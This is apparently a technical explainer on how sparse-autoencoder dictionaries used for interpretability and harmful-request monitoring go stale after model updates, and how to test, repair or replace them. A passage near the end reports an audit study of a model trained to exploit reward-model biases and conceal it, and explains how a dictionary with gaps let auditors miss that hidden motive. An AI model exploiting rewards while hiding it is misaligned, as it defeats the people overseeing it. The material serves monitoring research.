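Suppose the company's alarm works on English messages but fails after the assistant becomes available in Swahili. The dictionary may have no suitable feature, the feature may be too coarse, or it may be tied to the context in which the SAE learned it. To find out which, the engineers need harmful prompts of the new kind, along with harmless ones that share their topics and vocabulary. The results might look like this:

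| Cause | Alarm feature active on harmful prompts | Alarm feature active on similar harmless prompts | Accuracy of best other feature | Accuracy of probe on reconstruction | Accuracy of probe on raw activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feature | 8% | 7% | 59% | 66% | 95% |
| Feature too coarse | 92% | 81% | 62% | 72% | 95% |
| Feature tied to old context | 9% | 4% | 88% | 93% | 95% |

If the dictionary has no feature for a concept, combinations of other features may still detect part of it. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) reports this for image classes and warns that apparently accurate detection may cover only some of the images in a class. On one collection of photographs, the best combinations of SAE features reached an F1 score of 0.90. (F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of cases caught, and 1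 is perfect.) A linear classifier on the original representation reached 0.998, although it had more labelled examples. The paper also points out that a low rate of false alarms on unfamiliar input proves little; a feature that never activates on Swahili text, for example, has no false alarms on it.

A coarse feature covers the right concept along with others. In a dictionary with 4,096 features, Peng and colleagues found one that responded to the word "transform", the Transformers films, electrical transformers and operations in geometry. Their dictionary with 131,072 features had separate features for these. Coarse features can go unnoticed as long as the concepts they merge usually appear together. The web SAE's feature for mentions of harm might work as an alarm for users who rarely discuss violence innocently, but it would go off constantly for historians.

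A feature can fail in a new context because its threshold suits only the old one. Suppose a feature turns on when its encoder output exceeds 4. In English prompts, harmful content adds 3 to the output and the English text itself adds 2. Harmful prompts then reach 5 and harmless ones 2, so the alarm works. In Swahili, harmful content still adds 3, but the 2 from English is missing, so harmful prompts reach only 3 and the feature never turns on. The engineers can detect this by recording the encoder output before the threshold is applied, as Heindrich and colleagues did in their main analysis. Lowering the threshold to 2 for Swahili would repair the alarm, since harmless prompts there reach 0. In other cases the concept has a different feature in the new context, as it seemed to in several of the answerability datasets.

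Familiar concepts can also cause errors when they appear in new combinations. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) describes a test in which concept 1 appears with concept 2 during training, and concept 2 with concept 3, but concepts 1 and 3 never appear together. Both SAEs and linear probes can fail on the pair missing from training. A dense probe trained only on the old data is therefore a poor standard for judging the dictionary, and engineers should train the probe on examples of the new kind of input.

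### Testing on a known direction

The engineers can also repeat the refusal test from the Qwen study on their own material:

1. Collect harmful and harmless prompts of the new kind, matched for language, topic, length and format.
2. Subtract the model's average activation on the harmless prompts from its average on the harmful ones. Call the result $r$, and check on other prompts that it separates the two groups.
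3. Encode every prompt with the old SAE, average the feature values in each group, and subtract. The decoder turns this difference into the rebuilt direction:

$$\hat{r} = W_{\text{dec}}\,(\bar{f}_{\text{harmful}} - \bar{f}_{\text{harmless}})$$

4. Calculate the relative error, $\lVert r - \hat{r}\rVert^2 / \lVert r\rVert^2$.
5. Take the 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 features with the largest differences, find the combination of each set that best matches $r$, and record the error.
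6. Repeat everything on the old kind of prompt and compare.

A large error in step 4 means that the dictionary misses much of the direction or gets its strength wrong. If that error is small but the errors in step 5 fall slowly, the dictionary captures the information but spreads it over many features. The matching in step 1 is essential because if the harmful prompts are mostly in Swahili and the harmless ones mostly in English, $r$ will largely represent the language.

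Feeding $r$ itself into the SAE to see which features turn on fails, and Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024) show why in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* They tested Gemma 2 2B with a direction for corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction. The strongest feature had a value of 95, but a vector of zeros gave the same feature a value of 89. The direction is much shorter than a normal activation and lacks the parts that all activations share, so the encoder's constant term, $b_{\text{enc}}$, determines most of the result.

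An SAE also can't give a feature a negative value, but 51% of the features active on the prompts were stronger on the prompts without the behaviour and so should count negatively in the direction. Encoding the prompts first and subtracting afterwards, as in step 3, avoids both problems. Mayne and colleagues suggest this order but note that the SAE's error then enters twice.

A direction is an average, so it can look right even when the alarm misses many individual prompts. The engineers should also count how many of the new harmful prompts set off the alarm at its current threshold. With 100 prompts and a detection rate of 90%, the margin of error is about 6 percentage points, small enough to reveal a serious failure.

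Average reconstruction can't replace these checks, because it can be good long before the features settle. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on different amounts of data and compared each with a "full" SAE trained on 500 million activations. With 5 million activations, loss recovered was close to that of the full SAE. But for one design on Gemma 2 2B, only 2% of the features closely matched features of the full SAE at 5 million activations, and only 29% did at 50 million. Some of this mismatch would occur between any two training runs.

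If the company has no labelled examples yet, the engineers can start with a check based on O'Neill and colleagues' analysis of reconstruction errors. The engineers fit a linear map that predicts the SAE's error from the raw activation, then measure its accuracy on fresh text of both the old and the new kind. A more predictable error on the new text suggests that the dictionary is missing directions the model uses there. In O'Neill and colleagues' analysis, the general SAEs left more of this predictable error on medical text than the medical SAEs did. The engineers should first rule out a uniform error, because an SAE that made every reconstruction 10% too short would have a perfectly predictable error without missing any direction. Even then, the check doesn't show whether the missing directions are related to harm.

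## Repairing a stale dictionary

The smallest repairs, such as lowering the alarm's threshold or choosing a different feature for it, don't change the dictionary. If the dictionary reconstructs the new activations badly or has no feature for the concept, the engineers have to change the dictionary.

### Continued training

The simplest way to change a dictionary is to carry on training it, using activations from the new model. The researchers who tested Mistral-7B in 2024 did this with their base SAE:

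1. They ran 5 million tokens of the Pile, the collection the SAE had originally learned from, through the chat model.
2. They kept the original learning rate and sparsity penalty. The learning rate rose over the first 5% of the run and fell to zero over the last 20%.
3. They cut the batch size from 4,096 tokens to 256.

Training a chat SAE from scratch had taken 800 million tokens, 160 times as many as the repair. The repair used smaller batches, so it still took about 20,000 updates, compared with 195,000 for training from scratch. The table shows the results on the chat model with every token included.

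| SAE | L0 | Explained variance | Increase in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base SAE, unchanged | 170 | 32.2% | 0.14 |
| Base SAE after continued training | 86 | 65.4% | 0.11 |
| Chat SAE trained from scratch | 101 | 69.4% | 0.08 |

Most of the improvement comes from fixing a severe failure on the few tokens with huge activations, which occur at the start of texts and at newlines. With those tokens excluded, the unchanged SAE explained 60.9% of the variance and raised the loss by only 0.10, so continued training did much less for ordinary tokens. The repaired SAE also uses 15% fewer features per token than the new one, which may account for some of the remaining gap between them. The researchers had not tuned any settings, and better settings might close more of the gap.

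Better reconstruction does not guarantee better features. In the Pythia experiment by Gupte and colleagues, probes on the top few features still performed worse after continued training. Features can also change meaning, as some did in SAE-Track, so the old labels may no longer be accurate.

### Which text and which starting point

The Mistral researchers used no chat replies in their repair and suggested trying some. Smith and colleagues did so for the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. Google's earlier SAEs for that model had learned from pretraining text formatted as user prompts, without any replies. The researchers suspected that this was why their probes for harmful requests had done badly, so they compared several alternatives:

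- training new SAEs from scratch on chat data
- continuing to train the existing SAEs on chat data, starting from either the base SAE or the earlier chat SAE
- starting the chat training before the original training had finished, so that the total number of steps matched training from scratch
- resetting a random share of the features first, in case the existing ones were all "already taken"
- adding the prompts used to train the probes to the SAE's training text

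The probes did about equally well with all of these. Smith and colleagues recommend the easiest method, which is to take an SAE trained on pretraining text and continue training it on a little chat data. When they didn't reset any features, starting from the base SAE gave slightly better interpretability scores than starting from the earlier chat SAE. Resetting lowered the scores, perhaps because the new features had too little time to learn. The researchers acknowledge that the test may also have been too noisy to reveal real differences between the methods.

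None of the methods made the dictionary good enough for the company's alarm. The researchers trained probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 unfamiliar ones, with new jailbreaks and new ways of making harmless prompts look harmful. They scored each probe by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. A dense probe on the raw activations scored 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. Continued training closed only about half the gap between the SAE probes and the dense probes.

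The dictionary was also still losing information. Before the repair, a dense probe on the SAE's reconstruction scored 0.048 lower on unfamiliar prompts than one on the raw activations. After the repair, the gap was 0.039. The repair made single features much better at detecting harm, but it recovered only about a fifth of what the reconstruction lost.

The comparison slightly favours the dense probe. While inspecting SAE features, the researchers noticed one for question marks and realised that only their harmless training prompts contained questions. They removed this and other giveaways, which probably helped the dense probe generalise too.

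### Training on the model's output error

Ordinary SAE training treats two reconstruction errors of the same size as equally bad, even if only one of them changes the model's predictions. Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, adds a short final phase to correct this. At each step, the reconstruction replaces the real activations, and the loss includes the KL divergence between the resulting next-token probabilities and the model's normal ones:

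$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2 + \alpha\,\text{KL}\right), \qquad \alpha = \frac{\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2}{\text{KL}}$$

The factor $\alpha$ is recalculated for every batch but treated as a constant when the gradient is computed. If the squared error is 2 and the KL divergence is 0.01, then $\alpha$ is 200 and both terms equal 2. The loss is then 2, the same as the squared error alone, so a sparsity penalty tuned for the original training keeps its relative weight.

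This final phase covers the last 25 million training tokens, out of a total that is typically 250 million to 5 billion for an SAE. The learning rate falls steadily from 0.00005 to zero. On Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B, the phase reduced the increase in loss from splicing the SAE into the model by 20–50%. At most sparsity levels on Gemma, it matched or beat training on both errors from the start, in about half the time. It did worse with only 20 active features per token, where training had not converged.

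Karvonen applied this phase to SAEs whose models had not changed, so using it on a stale dictionary is an extrapolation. It may still help, because the error it corrects seems to be simple. A tiny LoRA adapter on the SAE gave more than half the benefit, and combining different corrections added little, which suggests that they all fix the same error. But a model update might introduce errors of a different kind.

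The effect on the features was mixed. For ReLU SAEs, probes on single features improved, but spurious correlation removal got worse. If the difference between harmful and harmless requests barely affects next-token predictions on the training text, the new term does little to make the SAE represent it. Loss recovered is also a less independent test after the SAE has trained on such a similar objective.

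### Adding features for new material

Another option is to freeze the old SAE and train a small second one on whatever it misses. Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, call this SAE Boost. The old SAE's error is $e = x - \hat{x}$, and the small SAE predicts it from the full activation:

$$\hat{e} = W_{\text{dec}}^{\text{new}}\,\sigma(W_{\text{enc}}^{\text{new}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}^{\text{new}})$$

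$$L = \lVert e - \hat{e}\rVert^2 + \lambda\,S$$

Here $S$ is the usual sparsity penalty on the new features. The combined reconstruction is $\hat{x} + \hat{e}$. The small SAE has no constant term in its decoder, so it adds nothing when none of its features is active. Engineers can train a small SAE for each new kind of text and add their outputs.

The researchers started with an SAE for layer 24 of Qwen2.5-7B, trained on educational web pages with 50 features active per token. For each of three new kinds of text (chemistry, Russian and United Nations debates), they trained 1,024 new features on a billion tokens, with about 5 of the new features active per token. They also tried several other methods, using the same amount of text for each. "Extended SAE" adds 1,024 random features to the old dictionary and trains only those. "Stitching" trains the whole SAE on the new text, then copies the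 1,024 features that changed most into the original.

| Method | Explained variance, UN debates | L0, UN debates | Explained variance, general text | L0, general text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 0.693 | 56 | 0.719 | 50 |
| SAE Boost | 0.774 | 61 | 0.719 | 50 |
| Extended SAE | 0.774 | 64 | 0.716 | 52 |
| Stitching | 0.703 | 57 | 0.719 | 50 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.850 | 50 | 0.515 | 81 |

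SAE Boost improved the fit on UN debates without worsening it on general text, but it gained only about half as much as full fine-tuning on the debates and 72% as much on Russian. Koriagin and colleagues conclude that SAE Boost offers the best balance, but its advantage over the extended SAE is small. The extended SAE explained slightly more variance on chemistry (0.726 against 0.716) and Russian (0.741 against 0.725), but it also activated more features, so a fair ranking would need to compare the two at equal L0.

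The additions interfered little with one another. With all three small SAEs switched on, explained variance was 0.770 on UN debates and 0.715 on general text. The new features seem meaningful too. In an automated test, the chemistry features had an average interpretability score of 0.75, against 0.67 for a sample of old features, although the old features' score came from web text. The old features most similar to a new feature for oxygen in chemistry were for numerical thresholds, people's names and risk.

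Too little training can make reconstruction worse. Small SAEs trained on fewer than 100 million tokens reduced explained variance on general text by up to 31%. Beyond 200 million tokens, the change was under 1%. Engineers who check only the score on the new text could stop training too soon and miss the damage.

The researchers changed the text but not the model, so the old features still worked. After a model update, though, the new features may correct the old ones' mistakes. In the toy example of the Golden Gate Bridge, fine-tuning moved the activation to (4, 2.7, 0.6), and the old TopK SAE wrongly turned on "rivers" instead of "San Francisco", leaving an error of about (−1.7, 2.7, −1.7). A new feature in that direction would repair the reconstruction perfectly, but it would mean "San Francisco, minus the rivers that the old SAE wrongly added". The "rivers" feature would still be active,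 so an alarm on it would still go off.

### Why full fine-tuning forgot general text

Fine-tuning the whole SAE on UN debates made the dictionary fit general text much worse. Fine-tuning on chemistry did more harm, reducing explained variance on general text to 0.448. Continued training on Mistral also updated the whole SAE but appeared to do no harm.

One difference is the training text. The Pile is broad, so most of the Mistral SAE's features probably kept receiving examples of what they represent. Training only on UN debates fits the dictionary to diplomatic language, and the loss has no term that preserves features for cookery or computer code. The amount of training also differed by a factor of 200, with a billion tokens in one case and 5 million in the other.

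The tests also differed. The Mistral researchers measured their repaired SAE on the Pile, the same dataset they had used to repair it, so they would not have detected forgetting on other kinds of text. The two results therefore don't conflict.

Neither experiment separates the effect of narrow text from that of long training. Koriagin and colleagues tried fine-tuning for different numbers of steps and with different mixtures of text, but SAE Boost still gave a better balance between UN debates and general text. A company that wants to update its whole dictionary would be sensible to mix in general text, keep the run short and stop if the fit to general text starts to worsen.

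Some of the forgetting may come from the thresholds. The researchers trained their SAEs with BatchTopK, then replaced it with fixed thresholds chosen on the training text. After fine-tuning on UN debates, L0 on general text rose from 50 to 81, so the thresholds probably let through too many features on that text. Choosing them again on a mixture of texts might undo some of the forgetting without further training.

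### Starting from another model's SAE

If the company moves to a larger model, the old SAE may not even accept the new activations, because they contain more numbers. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, get around this with two linear maps. Let $x_A$ and $x_B$ be the small and the large model's activations on the same token. The maps are fitted so that

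$$x_A \approx D\,x_B + d, \qquad x_B \approx U\,x_A + u$$

with an extra penalty that makes each map roughly undo the other. To process a new activation, one could map it down to the small model, apply the old SAE and map the result back up. Because the maps are linear apart from a constant, they combine with the SAE's own weights into a single new SAE:

$$W_{\text{enc}}' = W_{\text{enc}}D, \qquad b_{\text{enc}}' = W_{\text{enc}}\,d + b_{\text{enc}}$$

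$$W_{\text{dec}}' = U\,W_{\text{dec}}, \qquad b_{\text{dec}}' = U\,b_{\text{dec}} + u$$

Each feature keeps its number, and its old label becomes a first guess at its meaning in the new model.

An SAE transferred from a smaller model to a larger one is a poor dictionary until it gets more training. One moved from Gemma 2 2B to Gemma 2 9B left as much as 42% of the variance unexplained, partly because the small model's activations have 2,304 dimensions and the large model's have 3,584. The transferred SAE can't detect or reconstruct anything in the remaining 1,280.

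A transferred SAE works better as a starting point for further training. An SAE moved from Pythia-70M to Pythia-160M and then trained further reached about 90% explained variance with 30–50% fewer computing operations than one trained from a random start. That figure includes fitting the maps but assumes that the models' activations are already stored, so the overall saving could be smaller. For small dictionaries, fitting the maps took more computation than it saved.

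The researchers tested models of different sizes from the same family, not successive versions of one model. After an ordinary update, the old SAE still has the right dimensions, so retraining can start from it without a map. A map could still help if fine-tuning had mostly rotated the activations, as in the earlier two-dimensional example.

In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) go further to preserve labels. Their SAE has one numbered list of features for several models but a separate encoder and decoder for each model, so a feature can keep its label even if its direction differs between models. They first trained the SAE on four base models with about a billion parameters each.

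To attach a new model, they run the same text through all the models and train only the new model's encoder, decoder and constant terms. Half the time, the new decoder reconstructs the new model's activations from features selected by the original models' encoders. The rest of the time, it uses features selected by the new encoder. With features selected by its new encoder alone, Qwen3.5-2B reached 97% of its own SAE's explained variance, but only 43% when the second kind of training was left out. A linear map alone reached 67%.

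On the chat model Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, whose base version was among the original four, the method reached 100.6% of the explained variance of the model's own SAE. But the SAEs in this comparison were probably not fully trained. The original four models averaged 99.9% on the same kind of comparison but 96.6% against fully trained SAEs. The experiment used educational web pages even for the chat model, so it doesn't show how well the method works on conversations.

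This method could mislead a company checking what an update has done, because it trains the new model's encoder to match older models on which features are active. If fine-tuning changed when the model uses a concept, that training could hide the change. The labels did carry over for six features that Ognev and colleagues examined closely, with correlations of 0.64 to 0.99 between the activations of newly attached and original models. The features' effects on a model's output are less consistent. Among the original models, scores for how well a label described the activating text had correlations of about 0.9, while scores for the feature's effect on the output had correlations of only 0.37 to 0.46.

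### Changing the model to suit the SAE

Another option is to keep the SAE fixed and adjust the model. In *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, Chen, Engels and Tegmark (2025) insert a frozen SAE into the model and train LoRA adapters to make the model's predictions match those it made without the SAE. On Gemma 2 models of up to 27 billion parameters, training on 15 million tokens closed 30–55% of the gap in loss between the model with the SAE and the model without it.

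For these JumpReLU SAEs, the researchers put adapters only in the layers after the SAE. The SAE receives the same activations as before, so every feature has the same value on any given text. The only change is that the later layers have learned to compensate for the SAE's reconstruction error. If the company's alarm was failing before this repair, it will fail in the same way afterwards, even though the loss is much lower.

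With TopK SAEs, the researchers could also put adapters in earlier layers, which changes the activations the SAE reads. The features may then fit better, but they describe the adapted model. Unless the company deploys that model, its engineers will be studying a model that nobody uses. The adapted model could even stop representing a concept that the dictionary lacks, if its predictions on the training text don't depend on that concept.

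The method makes more sense for running a model with several SAEs inserted at once, for example to trace how features in one layer affect those in the next. With seven SAEs in Llama-3.1-8B, it cut the loss from 7.83 to 2.78. For a single SAE, Karvonen found that training the SAE on the output error did slightly better than adapting every layer of the model, and much better than adapting only the later ones.

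### Training a new SAE

The most extensive repair is to train a new dictionary from scratch, which lets engineers choose its size, design and training text. O'Neill and colleagues argue for training on text from a narrow subject, because a dictionary of reasonable size could then learn all the features that subject needs. That could suit a medical assistant, but it won't work for a general chat assistant, whose users ask about many subjects.

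For a chat model, how engineers feed in the text matters too. Most SAE training joins unrelated documents and cuts the result into equal-length blocks. The model's attention can then carry information from one document into the next, so the SAE learns from activations that would never occur in a real conversation. *Breaking the Block* (Li, Ye and colleagues, 2025) instead processes each conversation separately, formatted with the model's chat template.

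They compared this method with training on blocks of web text and on blocks of the same conversations, using 41 million tokens each time. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, their automated measure rated 21.1% of the features as high-quality, compared with 7.0% for the blocks of web text and 10.2% for the blocks of conversations. Because the second baseline used the same conversations, the choice of text can't explain the whole improvement. Access to longer texts is also an unlikely explanation, since nearly 97% of the conversations were short enough to fit in a single block. However, 41 million tokens is a small budget for an SAE, and the advantage might shrink with more training. Engineers can prepare text this way when they continue training an old SAE.

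### How recent releases handle chat models

Google changed its approach for its second SAE collection, *Gemma Scope 2*, released in December 2025. McDougall and colleagues started every chat SAE from the matching base SAE and continued training it on conversations. They took user prompts from two public collections, OpenAssistant and LMSYS-Chat-1M, and had the Gemma 3 chat models write the replies. They report that starting from the base SAEs made training converge faster and let them compare base and chat SAEs directly.

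McDougall and colleagues also gave a few of their SAEs a short final phase on the output error. Their loss has an adjustable weight $\beta$ for the KL term:

$$L = \frac{\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2 + \alpha\beta\,\text{KL}}{1 + \beta}$$

Setting $\beta$ to 1 gives Karvonen's loss, and setting it to 0 gives ordinary reconstruction training.

*Qwen-Scope* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, is a collection of SAEs for seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models. Six are base models, so anyone who applies their SAEs to a Qwen chat model is reusing a base dictionary and needs to test it first. The seventh, Qwen3.5-27B, is a chat model, but its SAEs were trained on pretraining text. They may still lack features that matter mainly in conversations, as Google's earlier chat SAEs seemed to.

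### Checking the repaired dictionary

A repair can create new problems, so the engineers should repeat the reconstruction tests on samples of general text and the new text that were not used in the repair. They should compare the old and repaired SAEs at a similar L0. In the UN debates experiment, checking only the debates would have made full fine-tuning look like the best method by far.

A good reconstruction score does not show that the repair has found the right directions. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs in which each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point, and these SAEs still reconstructed well. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random starting point has almost no chance of lying that close to any particular concept.

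To find out which features survived, the engineers can calculate the cosine similarity between each feature's old and new directions. They should also run the same text through both models, apply the old SAE to the old model and the repaired SAE to the new one, and compare which tokens activate each feature. The numbers below are invented.

| Cosine with old direction | Overlap of active tokens | Likely explanation |
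|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0.90 | The feature has survived, and its label probably still holds. |
| 0.97 | 0.25 | The direction is the same, but the feature responds to different text. |
| 0.45 | 0.88 | The concept has moved to a new direction. The alarm may still work, but steering needs the new direction. |
| 0.20 | 0.03 | A different feature has taken over this number. |

Either the model or the repair could cause the result in the second row. Running the repaired SAE on the old model helps to tell which. If the feature is active on its old tokens there, the model has probably changed how it uses the direction. If it isn't, the repair has probably changed the feature's encoder or threshold.

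A high cosine similarity shows that a direction has hardly moved, but not that it is right. Chen, Merullo and colleagues found that features initialized from a transferred SAE moved less during training than randomly initialized ones, and took this as a sign that the transferred features had started close to their final values. McDougall and colleagues drew a similar conclusion about crosscoders they initialized from ordinary SAEs. But Korznikov and colleagues showed experimentally that SAEs can reconstruct well while staying near almost any starting point, so features may also stay put because moving them would do little to reduce the training loss.

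The features the company relies on therefore need new labels, based on text from the new model's actual use. To judge the dictionary as a whole, Smith and colleagues recommend weighting each feature's interpretability score by how often the feature is active. Suppose 990 features score 0.9 but are each active on one token in 10,000, while 10 features score 0.3 and are each active on half of all tokens. The plain average is 0.89, but the weighted average is 0.31, which better reflects what an engineer would see when reading the active features on a typical token.

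The alarm needs a new threshold, because even a feature that has kept its meaning may now have larger or smaller values. The engineers should set the threshold on one set of labelled prompts and measure missed requests and false alarms on another. Both sets should exclude any harmful prompts used in the repair.

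## Deciding whether to reuse, adapt, retrain or do without

A company with an outdated dictionary can keep it, continue training it, replace it or switch to another method. Computing time is the easiest expense to estimate, and it is small for a single layer. New labels, new tests and the loss of continuity can be a much greater burden.

### The cost of a new dictionary

The estimates here are rough arithmetic, not published measurements. Suppose the model has 7 billion parameters and activations of 4,096 numbers each. Suppose also that the SAE has 131,072 features and takes its input from a layer halfway through the network.

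- Running a model takes about 2 operations per parameter for each token. Only the first half of the layers has to run, which takes 7 × 10⁹ operations.
- The SAE has 2 × 4,096 × 131,072 weights, or about 1.07 × 10⁹. Training takes about 6 operations per weight for each token, which adds 6.4 × 10⁹.

The total is about 1.3 × 10¹⁰ operations per token. Training from scratch on 800 million tokens, as the Mistral researchers did, would take about 10¹⁹ operations. Continuing to train an old SAE on 5 million tokens would take 1/160 as many. The table converts operations into time by assuming that one GPU sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, roughly 40% of the peak speed of an Nvidia H100.

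| Job | Operations | GPU time |
|---|---|---|
| Continue training one SAE, 5 million tokens | 6.7 × 10¹⁶ | 3 minutes |
| Train one new SAE, 800 million tokens | 1.1 × 10¹⁹ | 7.5 hours |
| Train new SAEs at all 32 layers | 1.8 × 10²⁰ | 122 hours |
| Label every feature of one SAE | 9.2 × 10¹⁹ | 64 hours |
| Label every feature of 32 SAEs | 2.9 × 10²¹ | 2,000 hours |

Training SAEs at all 32 layers takes about 16 times as much compute as training one, rather than 32 times, because the SAEs can share a single run of the model. The figures exclude failed runs and the search for good settings.

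The labelling estimate assumes that a model with 70 billion parameters reads 5,000 tokens per feature to write an explanation and check it. Labelling a new SAE then takes more than eight times as much compute as training it. Relabelling every feature after a 5-million-token repair would take over 1,000 times as much compute as the repair. It makes more sense to relabel only the features people use, plus a random sample to judge the rest.

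The company also has to retest every monitor built on the old features. To show with 95% confidence that a monitor raises a false alarm on fewer than one in 1,000 harmless prompts, the engineers need to run it on about 3,000 harmless prompts without a false alarm. All the monitors can share those prompts, but each needs its own harmful ones. Checking the labels on 200 harmful prompts for each of 20 monitors takes one person about 133 hours, at two minutes per label. The company can reuse the prompts after later updates, as long as its users still write in a similar way.

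### Why retraining breaks continuity

A retrained dictionary may have no counterpart for a feature the company relied on. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose measured this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* by pairing the features of two SAEs that differed only in their random seed. They chose the pairs to maximize the average cosine similarity, once using the encoder weights and once using the decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

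This test produced the 30% overlap mentioned earlier for large SAEs on Llama 3 8B. Smaller SAEs on Pythia-160M, with 32,768 features each, shared 42%. Features without a partner were often meaningful. One SAE had a clear feature for abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, but the closest feature in the other SAE responded to fragments of longer words. Even across nine Pythia SAEs, about 35% of the features in any one appeared in none of the others.

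Other evidence is more reassuring. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2, an older and smaller model, and found that a feature had on average about a 75% chance of reappearing in another SAE. Their dictionaries were an eighth the size of the Llama dictionaries, and they compared only decoder directions, a more lenient test. Paulo and Belrose found that larger dictionaries overlap less, longer training increases the overlap, and ReLU SAEs are more stable than TopK ones. They also cite earlier work in which small ReLU SAEs on GPT-2 shared more than 90% of their features. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reported that training was robust to the seed, but compared only two seeds.

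In the GPT-2 experiment, removing the stable features, those that kept reappearing, damaged reconstruction and next-token prediction much more than removing four times as many unstable features. Automatic explanations of the unstable features mentioned substrings 39% of the time, compared with 11% for the stable ones.

That is only limited reassurance for a company whose alarm tracks something rare. Unstable features were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, so a feature for harmful requests could easily be among the unstable ones. It could still be important despite its small effect on average loss. A monitor that uses many features should fare better, because Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable features together spanned much the same subspace from one seed to the next.

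Features with matching directions don't necessarily activate on the same inputs either. Nelson and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M and found an average similarity of 0.81 between matched directions, but an overlap of only 0.40 between the features active on the same input. Each SAE had 40 active features, so about 23 were shared. Allowing features to take negative values raised the overlap to 0.63, or about 31 shared features, but made reconstruction slightly worse.

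A monitor that needs several particular features is especially likely to lose at least one when the SAE is retrained. If each of five features independently has a 30% chance of having a counterpart in the new SAE, the chance that all five do is 0.2%. If each has a 75% chance, the chance that all five do is 24%.

Seed dependence also makes it hard to tell how much a model update changed the features. If 40% of the old features have a match in the new SAE, the company can't attribute the other 60% to the update until it knows how many would match between two SAEs trained on the same model. Measuring that baseline means training a second SAE with a different seed, which takes another 10¹⁹ operations. Continuing to train the old SAE mostly avoids the problem, because every feature starts from its old direction.

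### The cost of keeping the old one

Reusing a dictionary saves all this work, but the company may miss behaviour it wanted to catch. Suppose users send 200 harmful requests a day and the alarm's detection rate falls from 90% to 70% after an update. The company then misses 40 more requests a day. Nothing in the system reports the failure, since a drop in alarms could also mean that users are sending fewer harmful requests.

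A dictionary with gaps can lead an audit to the wrong conclusion. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a test on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a planted hidden motive. The model had learned from invented documents that reward models, which score answers during training, have certain biases. Further training taught it to exploit those biases and hide that it was doing so.

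In earlier work on this model, automated auditors could find the motive with an SAE trained on text that included the invented documents, but not with one trained without them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also trained their SAE on generic text, and it did not reliably help. It had features for individual habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but the auditors reported none for the idea that connected them. An auditor who relied on those features could have described the habits correctly and still missed the reason for them.

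Outdated labels can also mislead analysts. If a feature labelled "harmful request" now responds to medical questions, they may spend days investigating harmless conversations, or report a problem that doesn't exist. Relabelling that one feature takes a few minutes.

### Dense probes

If the company already knows what it wants to detect, it may not need a dictionary. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested probes in four situations where SAE features seemed likely to help: few training examples, classes of very unequal size, wrong labels, and test data that differed from the training data. SAE probes performed best on some datasets, but adding them to a combination of other methods did not consistently improve results.

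Kantamneni and colleagues also found that simple methods without an SAE could find spurious correlations and poor-quality datasets about as well as SAEs could. Given this and Google DeepMind's results on harmful requests, a dense probe is the sensible default for a known concept with labelled examples.

A dense probe can also become outdated, because it reads a fixed direction in the activations and fine-tuning can change what that direction represents. The four situations above concern the data, so they don't show how long a probe lasts when the model changes. But refitting one is quick. Running 4,000 labelled prompts of 200 tokens through half of the 7-billion-parameter model takes about 14 seconds on the GPU assumed above, and fitting the classifier adds little. A probe's main limitation is that it finds only what someone has thought to label.

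### The model's own neurons

Neurons need no training because they are already part of the model. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues argue in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (November 2026) that researchers gave up too soon on reading neurons individually. Researchers had largely stopped after finding neurons that responded to unrelated things. The paper stud
ies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sends each token through a few of many small MLPs called experts. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations to zero raised the loss by only 2.9%. Given a written description of a neuron, a language model could predict with 95% accuracy whether a text would activate it, although the comparison texts were random and so fairly easy to rule out.

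Some neurons seem easier to interpret from what they add to the residual stream than from what activates them. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that adds "John" in two unrelated prompts, one about the password cracker John the Ripper and one about who wrote the fourth Gospel. They found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues found that a model's computations can be described as sparsely with MLP neurons as with SAE features.

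The number of neurons is still a practical problem. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply to Tigges and colleagues, measured how many neurons 23 open models need per token to keep the rise in loss within 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. Across the largest model's 62 layers, that is about 4,600 neurons per layer on average, whereas SAEs often use around 100 features per token. Reading everything active on one token would therefore take far longer with neurons.

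Using a few chosen neurons is more practical. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that neurons usually detect harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, but better than keyword or similarity search. In the same study, neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did.

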